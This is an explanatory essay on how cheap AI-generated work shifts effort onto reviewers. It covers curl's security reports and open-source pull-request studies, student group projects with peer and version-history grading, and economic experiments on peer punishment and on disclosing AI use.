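To find out whether AI causes a net loss, researchers would need to record the hours that senders and all recipients spend on comparable tasks with and without AI, and have someone grade the finished work without knowing which of it used AI. Suppose AI saves a sender 90 minutes on a document, but three colleagues each spend 40 minutes more on it than on one written without AI. If the final result is no better, the team has lost half an hour. If only one colleague had to read it, the team would have saved 50 minutes.

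## What happened when open-source projects received cheap contributions?

Anyone may read, use and change the code of open-source software. Maintainers look after a project and decide what goes into its official version. Strangers who want to fix a fault or add a feature send them proposed changes, called pull requests, and a maintainer either merges each one into the shared code or closes it. Many maintainers are volunteers, whereas a company can pay its staff to review each other's work.

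If the maintainers merge a change, its author can show employers an accepted contribution to well-known software. The maintainers then have to keep the new code working, often long after its author has moved on. GitHub, the largest host of open-source projects, wrote in a February 2026 post, *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*, that maintainers have often asked, "Are you really trying to help me, or just help yourself?"

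The software is a public good, but an hour that maintainers spend on one pull request is an hour they can't spend on the others. Low-quality AI-generated contributions, usually called "AI slop" in open source, take up maintainers' review time rather than the submitter's. In *AI Slop and the Software Commons*, Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026) call the result a tragedy of the commons, in which each person gains by using a shared resource and together they exhaust it.

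Maintainers used to review weak first attempts willingly because some beginners went on to become regular contributors. One mentor quoted in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) said reviewing now felt like doing "free work for robots". If a beginner pastes the reviewer's comments into a chatbot, the project may gain neither good code nor a better contributor.

### curl and the false security reports

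curl is a free tool for transferring data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, estimates in *30 years of Internet transfers with curl* (2026) that it runs in thirty billion installations, in everything from phones to cars. In April 2019, curl began a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting vulnerabilities (faults that an attacker could exploit). It led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and over $100,000 in rewards, Stenberg wrote in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026).

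In earlier years, more than 15% of reports described a real vulnerability. In 2025 that share fell below 5%, while the number of reports more than doubled. Obvious AI slop explains only part of the drop. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) cites Stenberg's figure that slop made up 20% of the 2025 reports. Without those, the share describing a real vulnerability would still have been only about 6%. Stenberg thought that AI had also misled many of the other reporters, but that they hid it better.

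LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, reports that he tried several remedies before giving up on the bounty. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough.

curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. Stenberg suspected that money was a big part of why curl received more bad reports than other projects did. But the projects he compared it with, including Ruby, Node and Rails, also paid bounties, and their report numbers stayed flat or fell slightly. Money can't be the whole explanation.

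Pull requests caused curl much less trouble than security reports did. About 200 automated jobs test each pull request, and nobody needs to look at it until it passes. Stenberg had no comparable test for a written claim that curl was insecure, so a person had to investigate it.

### How other projects restricted contributions

Ghostty, a program for typing commands to a computer, requires contributors to disclose AI use and understand the code they submit, and it penalises low-effort AI work. According to GitHub, the project was moving towards an invitation-only system in which people discuss a change before sending code. Ghostty's creator, Mitchell Hashimoto, built a tool called Vouch that lets projects accept contributions only from people a trusted maintainer has vouched for. Projects that use it this way resemble the readers in Kuhle's model, who ignore unknown authors when they have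 too much to check.

tldraw, a company that makes drawing software for websites, went further. In January 2026 it announced on GitHub that it would automatically close pull requests from outside contributors. The game engine Godot was still accepting them in February, when Rémi Verschelde, one of its lead maintainers, described the AI submissions as draining and demoralising. He said that more funding to pay maintainers was the only viable solution he could think of.

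These choices partly reflect what each project would lose by turning away outside contributors. A company with its own programmers can manage without their code more easily than a community project that recruits its maintainers from among those contributors. Ghostty's approach still lets newcomers contribute, but only if somebody already knows them.

GitHub now lets any project turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, people the project has already given access. It was also considering letting projects require each pull request to link to an issue, a recorded problem or request. GitHub acknowledged that such restrictions can disproportionately affect first-time contributors acting in good faith, and it made the restrictions optional.

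Afroz and colleagues asked 229 open-source practitioners which remedies they would probably adopt. Of these, 73% were likely to tighten automated tests, and 71% were likely to close submissions with obvious warning signs without reviewing them. Only 34% were likely to rotate the work of sorting submissions or ask the wider community to help with it. Most respondents thus preferred reducing reviewers' work to sharing it among more people.

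### What the records show

*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had labelled or renamed as slop. It found 1,786 up to July 2026, in 76 projects, two of which accounted for 42% of the total. The monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May and then levelled off.

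Maintainers merged only 11 of these pull requests, but that isn't good evidence about AI-written code in general, because people mostly call something slop when they intend to reject it. The total number of these pull requests is also a minimum, since other projects may reject the same kind of work without calling it slop.

Half of the rejected pull requests were closed within about six and a half hours. Maintainers gave no reason in 439 cases. They rejected 141 pull requests for breaking the project's rules on AI, 122 for containing changes that made no sense to them, and 117 for looking AI-generated. Only 14% of the authors had disclosed AI use from the start. Two thirds had linked their pull request to an issue, so requiring such a link, as GitHub was considering, would not have stopped most of these pull requests.

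Afroz and colleagues looked for wider effects by comparing activity in 294 large projects in 2025 with a forecast based on the previous two years. The projects received about 520 more pull requests a week than forecast, an increase of 6.8%. Repeat contributors sent roughly 95% of the extra ones. One-time contributors sent only about 25 more a week, but maintainers merged about 41% of their pull requests, compared with a forecast of about 50%. Their merge rate fell much faster than their number of pull requests grew. The data don't include who used AI, and other changes in 2025 could have affected the results.

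*Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) compares pull requests from people with those from AI agents that write and submit changes themselves. The table gives acceptance rates for projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. The agents' pull requests date from January to July 2025.

| Who wrote the pull request | Number | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
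| OpenAI Codex | 20,993 | 85.8% |
| People | 6,149 | 82.6% |
| Cursor | 1,347 | 74.6% |
| Claude Code | 380 | 71.3% |
| Devin | 4,673 | 55.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 3,891 | 55.0% |

The agents' combined acceptance rate was about 77%, not far below the human one. But acceptance depends on who sends the code as well as how good it is. Farrag (2026) notes in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* that many of the agents' pull requests come from the account of a developer who already works on the project. Such a developer may need to do much less persuading than a stranger, or may be able to merge the change personally.

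*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares pull requests from agents and people within the same projects. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' pull requests and 53% of the human ones. Projects merged 95% of the approved agent pull requests and 96% of the approved human ones.

Some pull requests are rejected for reasons other than bad code. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 353 rejected pull requests by agents. About 36% showed a technical failure, such as a failed test, and 31% were rejected for reasons like duplication or inactivity. For the remaining third, there was too little evidence to determine the reason. Nakashima and colleagues had the same difficulty with pull requests by people. In their sample of rejected pull requests, 62% of those by people and 69% of those by agents came with no explanation.

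None of these studies measured how long reviewers spent reading. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2026) used details available at submission, such as description length and change size. These predicted acceptance well, but the number of comments and the time until merging only modestly. A project could perhaps guess which pull requests it will reject, but not how much work the others will take.

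Farrag studied how often reviewers point a contributor to existing code outside the change. They did this in about 6.5% of the 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests, with no robust difference from human pull requests. This is some evidence that agents don't need more reminders about the rest of a project than people do. But comments are a poor measure of reviewers' effort, since a maintainer can spend an hour reading a pull request and close it without commenting.

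### When users no longer visit the project

Koren and colleagues, economists at institutions including Central European University and the Kiel Institute, worry about a different problem. In "vibe coding", a person tells an AI agent what to build, and the agent chooses and combines existing open-source packages (reusable pieces of software). The person may never learn which packages the agent used, let alone visit the packages' websites or hire their developers.

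In the economists' model, a developer first spends effort building a package without knowing how good it will be. After finding out, the developer decides whether to release it, which takes more work on documentation and maintenance. The return comes through reputation, job offers and paid services, so it depends on how many people use the package and how much each user is worth to the developer. Developers release only the packages good enough to repay the extra work. The number they release is

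reward per user ÷ (work of releasing and maintaining a package × a constant).

Vibe coding makes new software cheaper to build because developers can combine existing packages more easily. But people who use a package through AI bring its developer no reward. If 70% of use goes through AI, the reward per user falls by 70%, while development costs fall by about 12%, which is only enough to offset an 11% fall in the reward.

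The number of available packages therefore also falls by 70%. With Koren and colleagues' preferred parameter values, their formulas imply that users end up about 36% worse off, even counting AI's convenience. If only developers used AI and everyone else still visited the projects, developers would start about 16% more packages and the average quality of released packages would rise by 5%.

The paper gives the example of Tailwind CSS, which web developers use to style pages. Its downloads have risen, but its creator reported that visits to its documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023, and revenue by close to 80%. To prevent such losses, Koren and colleagues suggest that AI companies share subscription income with the packages their agents use, much as Spotify pays musicians. In the 70% example, each AI user would have to bring in at least 84% as much as a direct user for developers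 to keep building as many packages as before.

The forecast depends heavily on how much work maintenance takes, which the model holds fixed. If AI halved the work of releasing and maintaining a package, the number of packages available would fall to 60% of its original level instead of 30%. If many bad reports doubled that work, the number would fall to 15%. The model counts bug reports as part of the contact with users that rewards developers, but most security reports that curl received in 2025 were a burden.

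### When the reports are right

In March 2026, curl returned to HackerOne, the reporting service it had left when it ended the bounty. A month later, in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that slop was no longer a problem. Almost every report now involved AI, but the share describing real vulnerabilities was back to 15 or 16%. People from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend. Better AI tools are therefore a more likely cause of the improvement than the end of curl's bounty.

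The number of reports had doubled again. Stenberg's rounded figures imply roughly the following for every 100 reports that curl received in 2024.

| Period | Reports | Real vulnerabilities | Other reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100 | 15 | 85 |
| 2025 | 200 | Under 10 | Over 190 |
| Spring 2026 | 400 | About 60 | About 340 |

In 2025, about 95% of the vulnerability reports that curl received didn't describe real vulnerabilities, and a perfect filter would have removed them. In 2026, the same filter would still have left curl with four times as many vulnerabilities to repair as in 2024. Many of the other reports were also useful, since about 43% of all the vulnerability reports received earlier in 2026 described an ordinary bug. By November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, nearly as many as its bounty had produced in almost seven years.

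Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of May 18, 2026 that 18 reports had arrived on one day that month, which would have been two months' worth two years earlier. In his June 5 email, he said he had apologised to contributors because security reports had kept him from reviewing their pull requests. Valid reports were now taking time away from other people's useful work, as slop had.

The curl maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July. Stenberg wrote in *What the bliss taught us* (2026) that they felt relieved almost immediately and went back to reviewing features and improving documentation. No emergency came up, though he couldn't yet be sure that attackers had gained nothing. In October, the maintainers began handling all but the more serious vulnerabilities in public, hoping that more people would help assess and fix them, but this also lets attackers see those flaws sooner.

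A correct bug report isn't always worth the time it takes to handle. On 5 November, an Anthropic service that scans open-source code sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, according to *curl on OSS-Scanner*. The other four weren't bugs, and one included a proposed change that would have created the flaw it described. Some reports came with nearly correct fixes, but more often a person had to work through a long text and write the fix. When Stenberg wrote about the scan, the maintainers still hadn't dealt with eleven of the reported bugs. He noted that AI tends to find problems no user has run into, and said curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

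Better filters and stricter entry rules can reduce slop, but a project with more valid reports than it can handle needs more people to write fixes, or AI-written fixes it can check quickly. Companies that depend on the software could pay for some of this. Stenberg had promised to keep supporting curl's paying customers during the July break, which gave other companies a reason to sign up, but none did. He concluded that they weren't worried. They may also have assumed that the maintainers would fix anything serious whether they paid or not, in which case they were free-riding, as Lee does when he leaves the report to Noor.

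## What happens in student group projects?

The two students, Ines and Karl, are a clearer case than most office teams because they share one mark and their teacher sees only the merged report.

Group members may also need different marks, however hard-working they are. Suppose the report counts for 20% of the course. Ines has averaged 68 on everything else and needs 70 overall to keep her scholarship, so she needs 78 on the report. Karl has averaged 55 and needs 40 overall to pass. He already has 44 marks from the rest of the course, so he would pass even with a zero on the report. If he only cares about passing, he would need some other reason to work on it, such as not wanting to let Ines down.

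Giving every member the same grade is common practice, according to Slapek, Seyedebrahimi and Yang (2025), in *AI-Driven Contribution Evaluation and Conflict Resolution*. They summarise research on group work, much of it from before AI, in which some students don't take responsibility for their part, the team comes to rely on its stronger members, and those members resent the others for getting credit. They treat this as loafing, and don't separate students who would have settled for a lower grade from students who wanted a good one but expected someone else to earn it.

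Records of who did what can't show why a student contributed little. *Analyzing Students' Emerging Roles Based on Quantity and Heterogeneity of Individual Contributions* (2025) sorted students in small online groups by how much they contributed and to how many parts of the work. One student it classed as a free rider said they hadn't really known the other members and were going to lead the next project.

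### When AI fills in for a teammate

Kharrufa, Alghamdi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Integration in Software Engineering Team Projects*, surveyed 39 students from a seven-week software project at a British university and interviewed eight of them. One team was disheartened to learn that a member wasn't going to do anything, but after they saw what AI could do, one of the others concluded, "So we don't really need them."

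In that team, the others prompted AI to do the weak member's work. This option also gives them less reason to persuade him to do it himself. An hour of persuasion could save them a weekend of writing his share by hand, but if they can generate a passable version in ten minutes, that is quicker than persuading him.

Some other students on the same course had to fix more of their teammates' work because of AI. One spent hours fixing a teammate's code and couldn't understand the mistakes, because nobody had mentioned that AI wrote it. Another, who merged everyone's work, had to debug code that teammates had treated as a black box. But a third thought that AI let people with little experience contribute a lot. It might do the same for Karl if he does little because he finds the work hard.

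There was less evidence of AI taking over a strong member's repair work. The closest example is a student who suggested pasting a design document into ChatGPT for feedback instead of always asking a teammate to review it. If Karl did that before sending Ines his half, she might have fewer faults to fix. These are a few students' accounts of early AI tools, so they show what can happen in a team but not how often.

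Larger surveys give more information about how many students use AI than about whose work it replaces. *How Do Software Engineering Students Use Generative AI in Real-World Capstone Projects?* (Mircea, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) covers a four-month course in Hannover in 2025/26, in which 178 students in 18 teams built software for outside clients. Of the 150 who answered the survey, 139 had used AI. The most common uses were writing or debugging code (97 students) and learning new technologies (96). Only 27 used it for high-level design.

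Students in Hannover who rated their own programming skills higher used AI slightly less often. Weaker members may have used it to keep up, but the correlation was weak (−0.17). The survey didn't measure what each member contributed, whether members fell out, or what grades they got. Students there typically passed if their project succeeded and they took an active part, so they had less reason to disagree about grades than Ines and Karl do.

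*Help or Harm?*, a conference poster, describes 125 students at the University of California, Irvine, who wrote a magazine article in groups of five. They had to use AI for at least 25% of the project, and most felt positive about it. Students who contributed ideas were more likely to take on leadership roles, but active students also tend to lead groups that don't use AI. Since every group had to use AI, the study can't show whether it changed who did the work.

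*Enhancing collaborative academic writing with generative artificial intelligence*, a study of 143 Korean students, comes closer to measuring results. Groups did better when they used AI for the content of their writing, but not when they used it only for things like grammar and vocabulary. This may be because stronger groups were more likely to use it for content. The Hannover, Irvine and Korean studies are all descriptive, and none shows whether AI replaced a weak member's effort, a strong member's corrections or the discussion between them.

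### Less checking and less discussion

In *Less Deliberate in Teams*, Nizamani, Nizamani and colleagues (2026) compared the same students working alone and in teams. They surveyed 96 students in a data analysis course at Virginia Tech after three individual assignments and three stages of a team project.

| | Individual assignments | Team project |
|---|---|---|
| Students who used AI | 84% | 64% |
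| AI users who ran tests on its output | 59.5% | 20.5% |
| AI users who didn't check its output at all | 3.7% | 8.1% |

Part of the drop in testing comes from the first stage of the project, when teams only planned and had no code to test. But leaving that stage out raises the team figure only to about 22%, by a rough calculation.

Nizamani and colleagues suggest that each student may have assumed somebody else would catch the errors. That would be free-riding, which is easy to do because nobody can see whether a teammate has tested anything. But the figures would look much the same if the teams had divided the work sensibly. If one member of each five-person team tests the code for everyone, only 20% of students will report running tests, yet the code may be as sound as if all five had tested it. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to know whether anyone in each team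 had tested the final version.

Partners also know little about each other's use of AI. *Students' Perception Accuracy of Partners' AI Use* (Graf, Beinstingel and colleagues, 2026) followed 103 pairs of students in Munich who spent a month programming a computer game. Three times during the project, each student estimated how much of their own and their partner's programming involved AI. At the start, 24% of the pairs substantially disagreed about which partner used AI more, for example because each claimed to be the heavier user. By the end, 14% still did.

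When students guessed which tasks their partner used AI for, their guesses mostly matched their own habits. Halfway through the project, they underestimated how often their partner had AI build an entire feature. So a student who uses AI only to find bugs will probably assume that their partner does the same, and may read the partner's half of the project less closely than they should.

Pairs who disagreed more at the start got lower marks, but the link was strong only among students who had done badly on an earlier programming test. For those pairs, the smallest disagreement that Graf and colleagues counted as substantial was associated with a mark about three points lower. For the stronger pairs, disagreement made almost no difference, perhaps because they could judge the code whoever had written it. The average mark was 96 out of 100, which left little room for differences to show. Disagreement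 may also just be a sign that two people don't talk much, which would hurt a project with or without AI.

AI replaced some of the discussion in a software architecture course at the University of Victoria. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026) studied 43 students who worked in teams of four or five to design and build a web application over a semester. They ran three surveys and held focus groups with eight of the 16 teams. One student preferred to ask AI rather than a teammate or a teacher because the deadlines were so tight. The paper also cites Salomon and colleagues' survey of 349 students on another project course, which found that students turned to AI before their teammates and worked together less directly as a result.

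Many of the Victoria students arrived motivated but had never used the programming tools the project required. One said of their team, "None of us felt like we knew more than the AI did." Several members of such a team may want high-quality work while none can tell a good draft from a bad one, a problem that a keen teammate can't solve. Another student described AI adding "a fix on top of a fix" to faults that nobody had repaired properly.

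Other students in the course kept control. Some already knew the tools, and others learned them during the project, helped by looser deadlines and a class on working with AI. Cassee and colleagues didn't count how many students were in each position. The course's teachers also kept teams with serious conflicts or idle members out of the focus groups to avoid uncomfortable sessions, so the study provides very little evidence about free-riding.

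### A good project can hide how little someone learned

If Karl and Ines worked for a consulting firm, everyone would benefit if Karl used AI to write his half of a report well. In a course, the report is mainly meant to teach them something through writing it. If Karl's AI draft is so good that Ines doesn't need to change a word, she gets her 78 without losing sleep and the teacher reads a sound report. Karl has learned nothing, but nobody who knows that has a reason to complain, whereas a bad draft would have annoyed Ines enough to mention it.

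Before AI, Karl's low target did less harm, because he had to read some of the sources to write even a thin half by hand. Ines would also learn about his topic if she had to rewrite his pages herself, but not if she has AI write a replacement and only skims it. Better AI can therefore raise the mark while both of them learn less.

The evidence on learning comes mostly from students' own accounts and from people working alone. One Victoria student called AI "useful for implementing this project, but didn't help learning". A study by Bassner and colleagues found that AI help substantially improved students' results on programming tasks but not their understanding of the concepts or the code. Neither source compares what members of the same team learned, so neither directly tests whether a free rider's AI contribution undermines the learning the project is meant to produce.

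Teachers have noticed similar gaps. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (Akbar, Challen and colleagues, 2026) summarises an online workshop in July 2026 where about seventy computing teachers compared experiences. One had given a class of 700 an open-ended programming project. About half the students met or exceeded expectations, but more of them failed the in-person tests, and when the teacher finally looked at the code, it was poor. The teacher thought the students hadn't cheated but had wrongly believed they were learning. This is one teacher's account, and something else about that year's class or tests could explain the failures.

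AI may also change which parts of a project separate good teams from bad ones. *When AI Can Build It, What Should We Assess?* (Shakiba, 2026) describes a 13-week engineering course at the University of Sydney in which 87 students in 17 teams could use AI for most of their work. With AI, teams more easily met basic requirements, such as software that installs properly and a tidy set of files. They still differed a lot in how well they integrated the parts of their projects, found the causes of failures and justified their choices. Shakiba gave integration more weight in the second assignment.

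That makes the marks a better guide to what a team can do, but it may also divide the work less equally in a team like Ines and Karl's. Karl can generate a part that meets the basic requirements. Ines needs the higher mark, so she will probably be the one who fits the parts together, which requires understanding all of them.

### Rating each other's work

To give members different marks, many courses ask them to rate each other. Slapek and colleagues looked at eleven widely used tools for assessing contributions, and ten of them used some version of this formula:

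individual mark = team mark × (member's average rating ÷ team's average rating)

Suppose Ines and Karl are in a team of four that earns a mark of 72. Karl's teammates give him an average rating of 50, and the other three members each average 90, so the team's average is 80. Multiplying the team mark by the ratio of each member's rating to the team's average gives Karl 45 and the others 81. Some tools narrow the gap by using the square root of that ratio, which would give Karl 57 and the others 76.

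The formula only moves marks around within the team, so each member gains by rating the others harshly. This matters most in a pair. If Ines rates Karl at 50 and he honestly rates her at 100, a team mark of 72 becomes 96 for her and 48 for him. If he dishonestly rates her at 50 too, they both get 72, which gains him 24 marks and cancels the adjustment.

In bigger teams, each rating counts for less, but friends can agree to rate each other well, and popular members may get more credit than they earned. Slapek and colleagues report that peer marks generally correlate strongly with teachers' marks, and that statistical corrections reduce the bias but don't remove it. AI adds a problem that no correction can fix, because Ines can rate only what she sees, and the Munich pairs suggest that she will mostly guess how Karl used AI from how she uses it herself.

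### Reading the version history

Programming teams usually keep a version history, a record of who changed which lines and when. In *TRACE*, Yu and Zagula (2025) built a system that turns these records into grades. By default, 60% of a student's mark depends on the quality of the project and 40% on a score for the student's own contribution. If a project earns 90 and the contribution scores are 100 for Ines and 30 for Karl, she gets 94 and he gets 66.

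In a trial with 20 students in five teams, a grading system's grades agreed closely with the teacher's (a correlation of 0.91), and grading took 45% less time. One student tried to look busy by submitting many changes that affected only comments and blank spaces. The system detected these changes and gave them less weight.

A student who submits working code that AI wrote would be harder to spot, because the history shows whose account the code came from but not who understood it. The history also doesn't record much of what Ines does. If she spends three hours finding a fault in Karl's code and fixes it by changing one line, she may get less credit than he gets for generating the other two hundred lines. Yu and Zagula acknowledge that their system has trouble measuring contributions such as design ideas, presentation work and keeping a team organised.

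Students in the Sydney course were asked to record their AI use in a journal attached to the version history, and to write an individual reflection on their contribution. But as Shakiba points out, a student can use AI to write the code, the journal and the reflection, and all three will then be consistent with each other. Tutors also didn't have time to compare them. The course coordinator looked through the teams' records every week and intervened three times, but nobody systematically checked every student.

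### Asking students to explain the work

Teachers can also question students in person, which makes it harder to rely on an AI-written answer. The Sydney teams gave an eight-minute demonstration followed by two minutes of questions. Every member was supposed to be able to explain any part of the project, but there was usually time for only one, occasionally two, to answer. If the team can choose who speaks, Karl can leave the explaining to Ines as well.

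Shakiba wants to extend the time for questions to about seven minutes per team, which would still give each member of a five-person team less than a minute and a half. Questioning all 87 students for five minutes each would take more than seven hours. In Hannover, tutors spoke alone with one member of each team every week, for five to fifteen minutes, about conflicts and the student's own work. With nine or ten people in a team, each student would get one or two such talks in four months.

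Even a long conversation can mislead a teacher about a student's work. Teachers at the workshop that Akbar and colleagues describe noted that a student who can't explain a system may not understand it, or may just be bad at explaining. Some students who had done the work still struggled with questions about what would happen if the design were different. Karl, who writes slowly in a second language, could seem like a free rider even though he wrote his half himself.

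A supervised exam gives everyone the same questions and more time to answer them. In Sydney, the exam counts for 30% of the course mark, and students must score at least 30% on it to pass the course. That minimum is low, because the two group projects count for another 50%. A student who barely reaches the minimum, but whose teammates earn him 90% on the projects, already has 54 marks out of 100 before any quizzes or weekly exercises.

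A higher minimum would catch more students who learned nothing, but it wouldn't show who did the group's work. Karl could pass because he knew the subject before the course, and Ines could do badly because she spent the week before the exam rewriting his half of the project.

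## Which rules keep effort and quality up when members disagree?

Ines and Karl have a teacher who can question them separately. Noor and Lee usually have no one but each other to check their work, so any rule they adopt has to work even though Lee would be content with a worse report.

### Pressure and fines between colleagues

Profit sharing should hardly motivate anyone in a large firm, because each worker receives only a small share of the profit their effort adds. Kandel and Lazear (1992), in *Peer Pressure and Partnerships*, studied how pressure from colleagues can make up for this. People who do less than their colleagues expect may feel guilt, even when nobody is watching, or shame, if others notice.

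The two partners who split their fees would do best to work six hours each, but both stop after two. Suppose each feels discomfort as bad as losing 20 euros for every hour they fall short of six. Both then work six hours, and each ends up 180 euros ahead instead of 100. But if they expect ten hours of each other, they still stop at six, and their discomfort over the other four is as bad as losing 80 euros. That leaves them no better off than if they felt no discomfort.

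AI weakens shame more than guilt. Ten fluent pages from an AI look like a weekend's work, so Lee needn't feel embarrassed in front of Noor, but he may still feel guilty about letting her down.

In laboratory games, players can also fine each other. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999), 112 students played the usual public goods game in groups of four for 20 rounds. In half of the rounds, players saw what each of the others had given and could then assign them punishment points. Each point took away a tenth of the recipient's earnings for that round. Assigning one point cost the punisher one token, and assigning ten cost 30.

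If all the players were selfish, none would pay to punish anyone, so none would have reason to fear fines. But the students did punish each other. In groups that stayed together, players who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received an average of 6.8 punishment points. If three players give 17 tokens each and the fourth gives nothing, he earns 40.4 tokens before punishment and about 13 after it. He would have earned 30.2 by giving 17 as well.

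In the last round with punishment, 82.5% of the players in these fixed groups gave all their tokens, while 53% of the same players gave nothing in the last round without it. Punishment also raised contributions when Fehr and Gächter reshuffled the groups after every round, so players had almost no chance of benefiting later if someone they had fined gave more.

Fines use up earnings, so higher contributions don't necessarily leave a group better off. Fines can also enforce a bad rule. In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017) changed the game so that each contribution lowered the earnings of both the giver and the group. Players still contributed more when others could punish them. A team could similarly shame its members into making unnecessary revisions.

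### When members disagree about a fair share

Fehr and Gächter's players all benefited equally, so equal contributions were an obvious standard. In *Enforcement of contribution norms in public good games with heterogeneous populations*, Reuben and Riedl (2013) tested fines in groups of three. In some groups, one member earned 0.75 for every token anyone contributed, while the other two earned 0.5.

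The table shows average contributions out of 20 tokens in both experiments.

| Group | Without fines | With fines |
|---|---|---|
| Four members alike, reshuffled every round (Fehr and Gächter) | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Four members alike, fixed (Fehr and Gächter) | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Three members alike, fixed (Reuben and Riedl) | 4.2 | 16.2 |
| One member benefits more (Reuben and Riedl): that member | 9.9 | 14.6 |
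| One member benefits more (Reuben and Riedl): each of the others | 8.6 | 12.2 |

In Reuben and Riedl's experiment, fines raised contributions by 12 tokens in groups whose members benefited equally, but by less than five in groups where one member benefited more. Part of the difference arises because the unequal groups contributed more even without fines. The increase among the two members with the lower return wasn't quite statistically significant, and the comparison used only seven groups without fines and ten with them.

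These members might disagree because one of them can collect the whole gain from the others' extra work. If the member with the higher return gives 20 tokens and the other two give ten each, all three earn 30. If the other two then double their contributions, she earns 45 and they still earn 30. Lee would be in a similar position to those two if Noor asked him to match her hours.

Reuben and Riedl inferred from the fines which rule players were enforcing. In groups that didn't reach full contributions, each side enforced the rule that suited it. The member who benefited more fined the others as if everyone should give the same, while the others fined her as if she should give twice as much, which would make everyone's earnings equal. This result is less secure than the contribution figures, because it weakened when Reuben and Riedl included the groups that did contribute fully. Four of the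 ten unequal groups contributed fully in at least half of the rounds, so disagreement doesn't always prevent cooperation.

Players agreed much more readily when one member had more to give. In groups where one person received 40 tokens and the others 20, both richer and poorer members enforced contributions in proportion to what each person had. With fines, the richer member gave 28.3 tokens on average and the others 15.4. Noor may therefore find it easier to agree on a fair split with a colleague who has half as much free time than with one who cares half as much about the report.

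Fines can also provoke retaliation. In *Normative conflict and feuds*, Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening (2012) found that people were much more likely to retaliate against a punishment when members benefited unequally and several rules for a fair contribution seemed reasonable. According to Reuben and Riedl's summary of that experiment, mixed groups earned less than uniform ones because of the extra retaliation. Reuben and Riedl's players never learned who had fined them, whereas Lee would know who had complained about his half.

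Disagreement may not be the main problem in mixed groups, though. Otten and colleagues asked 192 people, before they played, what each member should give. About a fifth wanted everyone to give everything, another fifth wanted equal earnings at the highest possible level, and another fifth wanted something in between. The researchers then put some people with others who shared their view and some with people who didn't, using the same returns as in Reuben and Riedl's unequal groups. Groups that disagreed contributed about as much as groups that agreed, and players didn't use fines to impose their own views.

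This tests disagreement more directly than the earlier experiments, which mostly inferred people's views from their behaviour. But Otten and colleagues didn't tell players what the others thought was fair. Noor and Lee might get on better if they never discussed what was fair, at least as long as both did a reasonable amount of work.

### Penalties when nobody can see the effort

In all these games, players saw exactly what each member had given before they fined anyone. Noor sees only Lee's ten pages and has to guess how much effort he put into them. If she fines him whenever she suspects AI, she will sometimes punish him for a section he wrote carefully. She could instead fine him only for faults she finds, but then she has to check the section first.

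Eriksson and Strimling (2012), in *The Hard Problem of Cooperation*, studied a game closer to her problem. Players had ten tokens a round and couldn't see how much each member gave to the shared pot. They could pay one token to inspect another member, whom the computer picked at random. If that member had given less than the required minimum, the member paid a fixed fine and the inspector received three tokens from the pot.

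The researchers first had 116 students in Sweden play four rounds without rules. They then grouped the four lowest contributors in each session together, and did the same with the four highest. The table shows what these groups gave in the last round under different rules.

| Rules | Low contributors | High contributors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.95 | 5.52 |
| Low minimum and small fine | 1.90 | 3.88 |
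| High minimum and large fine | 7.65 | 7.98 |
| Members vote on the minimum and the fine | 4.55 | 6.88 |

Strict rules almost eliminated the difference between the two kinds of group, even though people had to pay to see what others had done. So penalties can work without open records if inspections are reliable and frequent. The weak rules may have done some harm, since the high contributors gave less under them than with no rules. Eriksson and Strimling suggest that people might infer from a low minimum how little is acceptable, although the order of the rounds could also explain the drop. A team that asks only for "a complete draft" could have the same problem.

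When members could vote, the high contributors raised the fine at almost every opportunity, but the low contributors mostly didn't, although they had the most to gain. In the last round, the low contributors earned an average of 16.9 tokens under the strict rules and 13.3 under the rules they chose. A team made up mostly of people like Lee may therefore need a manager to set its rules.

Such inspections would be much harder to sustain if checking took longer. An inspection costs one token. An inspector who catches someone receives three tokens but loses 0.75 of a token from their own share of the pot, so inspecting pays only if the chance of catching someone is at least 44%. Players inspected more often than this would justify, perhaps because some of them liked catching cheats. If an inspection cost three tokens, the inspector would lose tokens even if they were certain to catch someone.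 Checking an AI-written argument for three hours is more like that case.

### Asking people to say that they used AI

A disclosure rule would save Noor from guessing, but others may think less of people who follow it. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports thirteen experiments in which people who disclosed their AI use were trusted less than people who didn't. This happened whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, though the effect was weaker among people who liked technology. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments showing that people expect others to see them as less competent and motivated if they use AI at work, and that others do see them that way.

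Lee therefore has a reason to stay quiet even if he used AI well. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell further when a third party exposed someone's AI use, but this gives him a reason to be honest only if exposure is likely. If Lee would lose twice as much trust by being exposed as by admitting his AI use, he does better to hide it whenever he thinks the chance of exposure is below half. With careful editing, the chance may be far lower. The people who disclose will then be mostly the honest ones, and they will lose trust that others keep by hiding their AI use.

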